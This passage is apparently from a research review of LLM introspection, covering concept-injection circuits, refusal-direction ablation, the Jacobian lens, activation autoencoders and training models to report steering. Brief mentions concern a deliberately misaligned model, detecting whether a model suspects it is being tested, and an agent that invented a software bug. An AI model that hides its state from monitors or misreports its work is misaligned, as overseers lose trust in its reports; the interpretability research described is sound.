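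A gate's activity falls in both directions, and a single transcoder feature cannot compute this from the injected vector alone. The researchers therefore searched earlier layers for features that become steadily more active as the injection gets stronger and that also suppress the gates. They found hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", most of them in the layers just after the injection. Some fit the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and similar turns of informal speech. With ⊣ again meaning "suppresses", the proposed circuit is

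injected concept → evidence carriers ⊣ gates → "No"

When the researchers reset all the carriers linked to the top gate, its activity roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Resetting features with weak links to the gate changed almost nothing. No small group of carriers was essential. The researchers had to reset 441,000 of them to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Copying all the carriers' injected values into normal runs raised detection in those runs to only about 10.5%.

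The circuit explains how Gemma reaches a "yes" better than it explains why Gemma detects some concepts and not others. Evidence carriers suppressed the top gate for trees, but also for monuments, which Gemma never detected. Across concepts, the gate's activity correlated only weakly with the detection rate (−0.23). Macar and colleagues suggest that the suppression is too weak for the concepts Gemma misses, but this correlation leaves most of the variation in detection rate unexplained.

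### Naming the concept is mostly a separate job

To measure naming separately from detection, the researchers began Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected an injected thought, then let the model finish the reply. Detection was best for injections in the middle layers, while naming kept improving for injections closer to the output. Resetting the gates removed most detection but lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

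This fits Lederman and Mahowald's behavioural finding that models often report an injection without being able to name the injected concept. Detection and naming are not fully separate, though. Resetting the evidence carriers lowered the naming rate to 38.3%, so some of the features that suppress the gates also help to identify the concept.

### What post-training adds

The base version of Gemma did not distinguish the two kinds of trial. It reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one. Macar and colleagues then studied OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released a version from every stage of post-training, to find out which stage changes this.

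The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce good answers. The next, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt x, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋. It minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log (π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Minimising L raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. DPO was the first stage after which OLMo made almost no false reports and still detected some injections.

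The researchers then trained the supervised version further on 5,000 preference pairs, changing one element of the method at a time. The table gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a model that cannot tell the trials apart should score about zero.

| Training | Score, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Supervised version, no further training | −11.5 |
| More supervised training, on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
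| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the starting model as a reference | +12.8 |
| Another method that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with the preferred answer chosen at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| DPO on the base model, skipping the supervised stage | +8.4 |

The contrast between better and worse answers evidently matters much more than their subject. Leaving out any one of eight subject areas still gave a score of at least 8.3. Training on multilingual data alone gave 14.9, while safety data alone gave 3.8. DPO alone is unlikely to explain the 38.2 scored by Google's finished Gemma model, because the researchers' best score from applying DPO to the base version was 4.6.

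The supervised version of OLMo had negative scores, meaning it reported an injection less often when there was one than when there was none. This may be partly because strong injections make replies incoherent, and the judge counted incoherent replies as failures to report. Injections could also make the model less certain in general, which would move its answers away from its default. In that case, DPO could turn a negative score into a positive one by changing the default, without creating a detector.

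The researchers' comparisons with the base version of Gemma do not settle this. The gates responded much more weakly to injections there, and no single block stood out. They take this as evidence that post-training builds the circuit, but a gate that maintains a default "no" has little function in a model that outputs "yes" 40% of the time. They also analysed the base version with transcoders trained on the finished model, and these may describe the base version less well.

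Base models, which have had no post-training, can use the traces of an injection to identify where it happened, at least when they don't have to decide whether one happened at all. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed the base version of OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into the activations on one of them, and asked which one. When the vector was four times as long as a typical activation, the model was right 89.6% of the time for injections at layer 0 and 37.7% at layer 6 (chance is 11.1%).

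Rubin and colleagues also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt. It reached 98.3% accuracy early in pretraining, when the model's own answers were still at chance. It reached 37.2% in a network with random weights, because attention spreads a large disturbance to later positions even without training. The information is therefore available with little or no training, and further training adds a way to use it. A commenter on the online summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* similarly suggests that preference training may connect the model's existing representations to a new kind of report, as it seems to do for refusals.

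### A hidden ability or a lower threshold?

Post-training may also hold reports back. Macar and colleagues suspected that a model trained to refuse harmful requests also learns to deny having thoughts. They computed a refusal direction r at each layer by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then removed some or all of it from the residual stream:

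h′ = h − w (h · r / ‖r‖²) r

The weight w controls how much of the direction is removed. With injections at half the usual strength, the removal raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which it both reported the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Across five models, the largest gain in detection, after subtracting the rise in false positives, ranged from 14.6 points for OLMo to 58.2 for Gemma. In most settings, removing a random direction instead produced no gain.

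Correct reports rose far more than false ones, as they should if denials had been hiding an ability. Gemma's ability to tell the trials apart may not have improved at all, however. Psychologists separate an observer's sensitivity from the threshold for saying "yes" with the measure

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Without the refusal direction, Gemma's d′ is about 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.8. If the unaltered model had the same sensitivity and only a stricter threshold, its detection rate of 10.8% would go with a false positive rate of about 0.1%. A few hundred trials would probably show that as zero.

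The figures are therefore consistent with a change in threshold alone, if the normal curve is a fair approximation. This supports the claim that the finished model contained information that was missing from its reports. It doesn't show what the information is about, since a model that responded only to disruption could have the same d′. The correct names add little evidence on that point, because continued steering tends to produce the name once the model has output "yes".

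Another experiment links the threshold more closely to denial. The researchers trained five finished models on about 1,000 preference pairs each. The preferred answer in each pair claimed some functional counterpart to human inner states, and the rejected answer stressed that an AI has none. Discrimination improved in all five models at the lower injection strength, and false reports stayed near zero. Training for an emotional style produced many false reports, and training for a tentative style had no effect. Kulveit and colleagues had seen signs of detection fade in a Qwen model's last layers, and they cite Macar and colleagues' results as evidence that post-training could be the cause.

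The largest gain came from a trained bias vector, which the researchers added to the output of one feed-forward block in every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts to make Gemma name the concept after an injection and report no injection otherwise. On 100 new concepts, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of detection with correct naming rose by 54.7, with no false positives. Because the vector is the same in every trial, the information about which trials contain an injection must come from the network's response to the injection.

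The bias vector did not make Gemma better at monitoring itself in general. Its ability to recognise text that someone else had inserted into its replies fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. The rate at which it acknowledged that a hint had changed its answer fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set of exam questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. The vector barely changed how well the model spotted false statements in conversations and answers to questions. Macar and colleagues attribute the losses to the short, assertive answers they used in training. That is plausible, because the logit lens shows that the vector promotes "YES" at layers 33 to 36. With the vector in place, the top gate was also largely inactive, and later layers contributed more to the answer.

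The prompt can affect whether such an intervention uncovers information. In experiments with images, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added a direction that makes a model more willing to report injections. Under a prompt that asked about injected thoughts first, reports rose from none to 80% of trials, and in 38.7% the model correctly reported the concept as a thought. It made one false report on 12 neutral images. Under their standard prompt, the model made false reports 83% of the time with the same direction added, giving answers such as "apple" and "happiness".

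### Ten positions and one token

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues used a ten-position task that a model cannot pass just by being willing to say "yes". The prompt lists ten words, each with a label. The researchers add a concept vector to the activation of one word, or of none, and the model has to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They take as its answer whichever allowed option scores highest as the first output token. The text is always the same, no judge has to interpret a reply, and the model has written nothing from which it could infer the injection.

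The labels were digits, letters or number words, in normal or shuffled order. The table gives averages over these six settings and, for trials without an injection, also the result from the worst setting.

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct position after an injection | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| Correct "none" without an injection | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Correct "none" in the worst setting | 73.3% | 13.3% | 50.0% |

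The models named the correct position far more often than the 10% expected from guessing, but were less consistent at recognising when there was no injection. With shuffled digits, Llama named a position in 87% of the trials without an injection, so its answers carried some information about where an injection was but very little about whether there was one. The rates for trials without an injection are imprecise because each setting had only 30 such prompts.

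The accuracies also come from favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located best, and tested it on 100 of these with new lists of words. They also chose the best layer and strength for each model, injecting at layer 0 or 3 with a vector three to six times as long as the original activation. This leaves little of the original word at that position, so the model may only need to find the position that no longer looks like a word.

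Two controls address simpler explanations. When the researchers replaced a word with the concept's name or a random word, without an injection, the models picked that position in only 0.9% to 11.1% of trials. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was only 0.8% for Qwen, 6.7% for Llama and 0% for Gemma, and the models did not report more injections than usual. Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to the content of the injection, not just to a disturbance.

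The random-vector control does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers kept the concepts that worked best but did not select random vectors in the same way. When they tested concepts from the bottom of their shortlist, Qwen's accuracy was 1.7%, not far above its result for random vectors, though Llama and Gemma still reached 21.0% and 18.3%. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, half of the injections were random vectors, so the model's overall accuracy of 89.6% means it located at least 79% of them. Random vectors may have been easier to find in that experiment because the vectors covered a whole sentence or because the model could not answer "none".

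### Heads for whether and heads for where

Only attention can carry information about an injection from a listed word to the end of the prompt, so Zou and colleagues looked for the attention heads that do this. They first trained a search procedure to find the 32 middle-layer heads whose outputs most affected whether the model named any position. They called these gate heads and tested them by copying their outputs at the final token between runs with and without an injection.

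Giving the gate heads their normal outputs during an injection raised the share of "none" answers from 37.7% to 81.5% in Qwen, from 25.3% to 60.7% in Llama and from 23.8% to 80.7% in Gemma. Giving them their outputs from an injected run during a normal run had the opposite effect. In Gemma, for example, false reports of a position rose from 12.2% to 62.6%. Since the procedure selected the heads for having such effects, the better evidence is that they also had them with new concepts and words, and that random groups of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects on the validation data.

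In a later layer, one or two heads per model strongly influenced which position the model named. During an injection, these router heads attend to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different word, that word's label became the most common answer, at 63.2% in Qwen, 70.0% in Llama and 36.0% in Gemma. Gemma still named the position of the actual injection in 27.6% of trials, so it must have another source of location information.

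In the crossed patching test, the researchers started with a normal run, then gave the gate heads their outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads their outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. In a separate test, the researchers reset the gate heads during a real injection but supplied injected outputs to the router heads. The models still answered "none" in 54% to 76% of trials, about two to three times as often as without the intervention. Information about the location was available, but the models usually did not report it.

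The researchers also asked why some concepts are easier to locate. Ignoring a smaller term, the injection changes the score that a gate head gives to position t by

Δs_t ≈ (Δk_t · q) / √d

where Δk_t is the change in the key at that position, q is the query at the end of the prompt and d is the length of the vectors. The main component of the change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for well-located concepts as for poorly located ones, but its projection onto the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. The direction of a disturbance therefore matters more than its size, as it did for Gemma 3 27B.

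The gate heads explain much less of Llama's behaviour than of Qwen's or Gemma's. Removing the five main components of the change in the heads' outputs lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma, but only from 69.3% to 57.4% in Llama.

### How the two accounts fit together

"Gate" means nearly opposite things in the two papers. Macar and colleagues' gates are feed-forward features that push the model towards answering "no" until an injection suppresses them, while Zou and colleagues' gate heads carry a signal that makes a report more likely. In both accounts, the model denies an injection by default, a signal overcomes that denial, and partly separate mechanisms handle the details.

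The two studies seem to disagree about attention. Macar and colleagues found that none of the 50 attention heads that seemed most influential helped to predict which concepts Gemma would detect. The disagreement may only reflect where each group injected the vector. Under Lindsey's procedure, which Macar and colleagues adapted, the vector is also present where the model begins its answer, and feed-forward blocks can respond to it there. In the ten-word task, attention has to carry the signal from an earlier word. Neither study analysed the other's components, so they may have found different parts of one mechanism or two separate mechanisms.

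Zou and colleagues criticise the earlier study by Macar and colleagues for relying on transcoders, which only approximate the model, and on a language model's judgement of free replies. Their own measurements are cleaner, but they cover a narrower ability in smaller models, using concepts chosen for success. Macar and colleagues ablated the layer 45 block without a transcoder, so that part of their account does not depend on the approximation.

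### Is either circuit second-order?

Zou and colleagues argue that their results support metacognitive representation, Lindsey's fourth criterion. If a model simply translated an injection into a label, supplying the location should be enough to produce the report. It wasn't, so they conclude that some further process must regulate whether the model reports the information it has. They accept that this process may begin with detecting an anomaly, but they regard that as a first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it.

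But ordinary tasks also need a regulating step. A model that has to find the misspelt word in a list, or answer "none", must decide whether any word is misspelt as well as which one. This does not require introspection, but it could use the same two groups of heads. The word-replacement control does not test this possibility, because its prompt asked about hidden changes, not odd words. Researchers could do so by giving the models a list with a visible error and checking whether resetting the same gate heads makes them answer "none".

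The features in Gemma 3 27B also look first-order. The gates respond to negative answers in ordinary text, and many of the carriers represent subjects such as geology or astronomy. None of the features described represents "my processing is abnormal". The circuit resembles one in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which familiarity with a name switches off a default refusal. The signal in that circuit concerned the name rather than the network.

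Many different concepts, and even opposite directions, act on the same gates, roughly as expected if the gates carried a general signal of abnormality. This is one point in the circuit's favour, given the kinds of evidence that Singh and colleagues ask for. There is less evidence that Gemma uses the signal as information about its own processing. Macar and colleagues do not claim genuine introspection, which they find hard to distinguish from a simulation of it. They say only that the reports depend on internal states in a non-trivial way.

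To narrow this down, researchers could inject the same concepts while asking Gemma an unrelated question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and record the gates' activity. If it fell just as far, the gates would be part of how Gemma produces a "no" answer to any question, and other features would have to preserve the factual answer. If it fell only for questions about injected thoughts, the network would be combining the disturbance with a question about its own state, which a general anomaly detector does not do.

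## Putting internal states into words: the Jacobian lens and trained reporters

Injecting a concept gives researchers a known state to ask the model about, but an artificial one. To find out which ordinary states a model can report, they need a description of those states that does not come from the model's answers. Some recent tools compute this description from the network with a fixed formula, and others are language models trained to describe activations. A tool may read a state that the model cannot report, and a model may report a state without representing that it is in that state.

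### One direction for every word

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For any activation, it ranks the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it gives the effect of a tiny change in the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t on the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′. The researchers averaged this table over positions and over 1,000 short texts:

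J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all texts

They then applied the network's usual last steps, a rescaling (norm) and the unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token. In a single text, a concept's effect depends on how the model is using it. Averaging across texts removes most of this dependence and leaves a general tendency to output the word for that concept.

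The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. The two lenses agree near the output but not earlier. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until more than halfway through the network. On six sets of prompts with a known, unstated intermediate step, the J-lens found the step more reliably than the logit lens did. The margin was modest on two sets and large on the other four.

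Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once, so the researchers approximate an activation by a sum of at most about 25 J-lens vectors with no negative weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they used for most tests, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The lists were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and showed little besides the next word in the last few.

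### Swapping an unspoken word

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport and then named it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens list just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions and left the rest unchanged, the model named rugby. The J-lens nearly guarantees some such effect, because it selects directions for their influence on the model's output.

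It does not guarantee that other directions carrying the same concept would work worse. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues used Lindsey's method to make a vector for each concept, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

They made a similar comparison with questions that have an unspoken step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the question or the answer. The table gives the share of silent-choice trials in which the replacement reached the model's top five answers, and the share of unspoken-step trials in which the top answer changed to match the replacement.

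| Direction swapped | Silent choice | Unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a separately made vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space values held at normal | 0% | 6% |

In the silent-choice test, the researchers scaled both parts to the same length, which boosted the J-space part nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The first column therefore shows that the J-space part has more effect for its size, not that it contributes more at its natural strength. The last row is better evidence because when the concept could not enter the J-space, the remaining 93% of its vector had no effect on the reported choice.

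Swaps of the unspoken step ("spider") took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer ("eight"), by about 17% of the network's depth. The network therefore seems to compute the answer from the step. This result would be harder to explain if the "spider" vector also partly encoded "eight" and swapping it changed the answer directly.

The same swap can change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way.

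Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the question about injected thoughts. When they began Sonnet's reply with a claim that it had detected one, its most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens already showed "elephant" while the model was reading the question. Default guesses like Qwen's "apple" could also be words that the question brings to mind. Injecting the J-lens vector for "lightning" into the question made the model name lightning instead, and this worked for most concepts. Since the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the test seems to measure whether the model can name an injected concept rather than whether it notices one.

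A small group of attention heads is important for the model's ability to name an injected concept. These are the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully between positions. Disabling them lowered the rate at which the model named the concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads from the same layers did not lower it.

### What the model can use but not report

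The J-space offers a direct way to separate information a model uses from information it can report. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters each line contains. During this task, no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and an intervention that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model had to state the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lists, and the same intervention changed its answer from 46 to 65.

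The network represented the count in both cases, but the J-lens detected it only when the task required a report or a further step, such as giving the first letter of the number. A probe would not reveal this difference, because it can decode the count in either form. Moving the count into the J-space makes it reportable but does not make it second-order.

Other tasks show the same split. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into it.

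In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken step to nearly zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment judgements and finding answers in a passage. Translation and sonnet writing fell well below the level of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

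After the J-space was removed, the model still wrote fluently, but its descriptions of its own stream of consciousness became detached and mechanical. So did its descriptions of how a person feels while waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore supports language about experience in general, which is a reason not to treat such language as a reading of the model's own states.

### Words for the act of thinking

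The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. On the copied words, the J-lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The prompt contained neither number, so the model must have done the calculation silently. In Lindsey's aquarium experiment, by contrast, the word found was one the prompt had mentioned.

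When told to ignore a concept, the model represented it less than when told to focus on it, but more than when the prompt gave no such instruction. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of something think of it more. But in further tests, merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so the mention alone could explain the increase over no instruction, as it could in Lindsey's experiment.

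Alongside the words related to oranges, the lists contained "thinking", "imagine" and "focused". These describe a mental act, as a second-order representation would, but they also describe the task in the prompt, and the network has to represent that task to carry it out.

A stranger result came from telling the model not to think about one of 40 concepts while it copied a sentence. The concept appeared in the J-space in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and words beginning with "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. The "fail" and "damn" words never appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept.

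Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a trace of metacognition, in which the model registers its own lapse, but they note that they have not shown that the lapse causes the words. An assistant might simply associate such instructions with failure. Suppression almost never succeeded, so there were no successful trials for comparison. Researchers could create them by removing the forbidden concept from the J-space while keeping the instruction. If "damn" disappeared too, that would show that it depends on the model's internal state and not only on the prompt. Most evidence on second-order representation does not show this dependence.

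In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared in the J-space, much more strongly than after a preferred option, a factual error or a choice that contradicted another person's preferences. The model still argued for the option it had been given in 88% of cases. The network apparently distinguishes the assistant's own preferences from other people's, and can represent a conflict with the assistant's preferences that its text does not mention. But the signal may be about the assistant character rather than the network's own computation.

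Gurnee and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the J-space holds higher-order representations or just first-order ones that are easier to access. They also write that words for mental acts are not the norm in the J-lens lists.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible in the brain when it enters a shared space from which many specialised processes can read. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, call the work a landmark. They see clear signs that Claude makes information globally available, but only preliminary signs of self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about itself and reasons with it. To investigate self-monitoring, they propose testing whether the J-space carries the model's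 confidence, its detection of errors, and the limits of what it knows.

Gurnee and colleagues cite structural evidence for a workspace. According to Anthropic, in some parts of the network, J-space patterns have about a hundred times as many components reading from or writing to them as ordinary patterns do. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, includes a more cautious assessment by Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI. They accept that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single stream with shared mechanisms for entering it and acting on the rest of the network. The J-lens selects directions with large effects on later text, so some of their wide influence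 would be expected even if each direction acted by a separate route.

Whether reportable states form a single stream matters for introspection, because one mechanism might monitor everything in such a stream. If the states have little in common beyond their connection to words, a model could report thousands of them even if nothing in the network represents "what I am thinking now".

The collection also contains a partial replication. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using only 25 texts. Swapping the model's silent choice had a weak effect in the expected direction, and telling the model to think about something worked moderately well. Tests with unspoken steps in another language also worked. Tests on rhyming and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thinks mistakes or a weaker model may be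 the reason.

On factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the final answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that the directions for pairs such as France and Paris are related, so changing one partly changes the other. The earlier effect of the step in Sonnet is evidence against this explanation for that model, but the explanation has not been ruled out for Qwen. Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the J-lens partly reads, but expresses no strong opinion on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

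Nanda's group also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in Qwen's J-space when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun. Nanda's best guess is that the tokens mark a decision to work out what kind of text the model is reading. If so, they would be about the network's own processing. But they might only mean that the sentence is unclear, and the preliminary results do not show which interpretation is right.

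### Language models that describe activations

The J-lens can list "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it can't express how they are related. A language model trained to describe activations can write whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two such models together. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into text, and a reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation ĥ:

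ĥ = R(V(h))

Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, because a text that omits too much will not allow a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations became more informative during training, even though the reward measured only reconstruction. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They report that these agents did better than agents using the comparison methods and could succeed without access to the misaligned model's training data.

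A good reconstruction does not guarantee that every sentence in the explanation is true, because the reconstructor may ignore an invented detail, or the two models may come to use a phrase in a sense that a human reader would not guess. The parts of an activation that matter most for behaviour can also be small. In the silent-choice test, the J-space part held only 6 to 7% of a concept vector's variance but controlled the report. An explanation could omit that part entirely and still allow a reconstruction that captures over 90% of the variance. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demonstration with Llama 70B and Gemma 27B, warns users that explanations can be incorrect.

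Researchers can check an explanation one statement at a time. If the explanation mentions a French speaker, they can delete that statement, reconstruct the activation again and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it does not, the reconstructor was not using the statement. They can also subtract one reconstruction from the other and use the difference as a steering vector. If the vector captures a real representation of French, steering with it should change the model's behaviour in a way that fits the description.

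Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods as ways to detect whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Nanda thinks the methods' agreement supports both to some extent, but expects them to share some errors because both rely on the structure of the model's word vectors.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. It needs examples with known answers, and its training minimises

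L = −log p(answer | question, h)

The question could be which language the text is in, or whether the model is about to refuse. An oracle can learn to guess from the question alone. To catch this, researchers can keep the question and replace the activation h with one from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, the oracle did not get it from the activation.

Correct answers can also be less informative than they look, because an activation taken at the end of a sentence carries much of the sentence's meaning. An oracle could recover that meaning and infer the rest, as an outsider would from the text. Oracles should therefore be compared with a similar model that receives the text itself. Gurnee and colleagues consider oracles and autoencoders more expressive than the J-lens, but also more compute-intensive and more likely to make things up.

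All of these tools read the model's states from outside. Like a successful probe, even a perfect verbaliser would show only that the activation contains the information, not that the original model could report it.

### Reading a familiar format

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* comes closer to self-report. It trains models to describe their own features and to predict the effects of activation patching and of removing parts of a prompt. The correct answers come from other interpretability methods. A model generally explained its own computations better than another model did, even when the other model was more capable.

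This looks like privileged access, but a shared format could also produce it. Suppose that models A and B represent exactly the same facts, but that B's activations are a rotated version of A's, so that h_B = Q h_A. A component of A that reads a fact by computing w · h_A has a counterpart in B with weights Qw, and both get the same result:

(Qw) · (Q h_A) = w · h_A

If a researcher feeds A's activation to B, B computes (Qw) · h_A, which is generally a different number. B must first learn to undo the rotation and A doesn't, so A will do better from the same number of training examples, although neither model represents anything about itself.

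A tool can work better on one model's activations than on another's without introspecting. For example, a Jacobian lens computed for Sonnet 4.5 would be useless on Qwen, because its matrix fits Sonnet's coordinates.

Researchers could remove much of this advantage by giving B a conversion between the two formats, fitted on unrelated text. If A still did better after both had trained on plenty of examples, the remaining advantage would be more interesting. They could also compare how well A describes its current activations with how well it describes activations saved from another conversation. If A does equally well on both, it is reading a familiar format, and its performance doesn't depend on whether the state is its own.

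Many of these methods also differ from introspection because a researcher extracts an activation and gives it to the model as an input. A model with introspective access would have to find the relevant state during its own run.

### Training a model to notice steering

Concept injection lets researchers train that ability because they know the right answer on every trial. Fonseca Rivera (2025) did this with DeepSeek-7B in *Training Introspective Behavior*. Before training, the model reported an injection in 3 of 240 trials and named the right concept once. It also falsely reported an injection in 4 of 60 trials without one.

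Fonseca Rivera trained a low-rank adapter, with about 31 million parameters, for the model's attention matrices. In half of the training examples, the model received one of 40 concept vectors and had to output "I detect an injected thought about" followed by the concept. In the other half, it received no vector and had to deny detecting anything. The injection affected only the last token of the prompt, so the model had to carry the information forward while writing its answer.

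On 20 new concepts, the trained model reported 95% of injections at all four strengths. It reported and correctly named 85% at the lowest strength but only 55% at the highest, where it often repeated itself. It made no false reports in 60 control trials. But the control trials contained no injected concept, so they differed at most in the wording of the question, and the training used only five wordings.

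The model's ability to name new concepts also has a fairly simple explanation. Fonseca Rivera recorded each vector at the last token of a request such as "Tell me about volcano", where the model is about to talk about volcanoes, then added it at the corresponding position of another prompt, in the same layer. The vector should therefore already push the model towards talking about volcanoes, and training may have taught the model little more than to say a fixed phrase first.

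Fonseca Rivera says the model meets Lindsey's criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality on this task, but does not claim metacognitive representation. That caution seems right, because the negative examples contained no disturbance of any kind, so the model could have satisfied the training by reporting every large disturbance.

In a later version of the study, *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa extended the training to seven models. The best one detected 95.5% of injections of unseen concepts and named the concept in 71.2%, again without false reports. The models detected vectors made by other methods better when those vectors pointed in similar directions to the training vectors. A general monitor of abnormal processing should not depend so much on direction, so the models seem to have learned something more like a detector for one family of vectors.

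The trained models were also easier to steer than before. If a model represented that something had altered its processing, it could use this information to discount the influence, much as a person might discount a mood after learning that a drug had caused it. The result shows that a model can learn to report an intervention without becoming any better at resisting it. But the training didn't reward resistance, so the result doesn't show that models can't use the information this way.

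### Does training reveal the ability or create it?

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that the original network already carried an injected vector forward in a roughly linear way. On their account, fine-tuning redirected this existing pathway and connected it to the report.

That is less surprising than it sounds, because any injected vector that affects the output must leave some trace in later layers. With enough examples, researchers could probably train a model to report many properties of its activations, including ones that play no role in its normal behaviour. An adapter with 31 million parameters is large enough for training to create a new detector. The constant bias vector that Macar and colleagues trained for Gemma is better evidence of an existing ability.

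Researchers could measure how much the training contributes by training a model on two reporting tasks that are equally hard for a probe. In one, the model would report a state that it uses, such as its confidence in an answer. In the other, it would report its position along an arbitrary direction. If it learned the first from far fewer examples, that would suggest it already had some access to that state. If it learned both equally fast, the training would probably be creating the access. Researchers could also test whether training on injected concepts improves reports about natural states, such as a failure to recall a fact.

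Training a model to report its internal states can also change those states. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through about 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the context showed that an agent had invented a software bug, and the model had to summarise its progress. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

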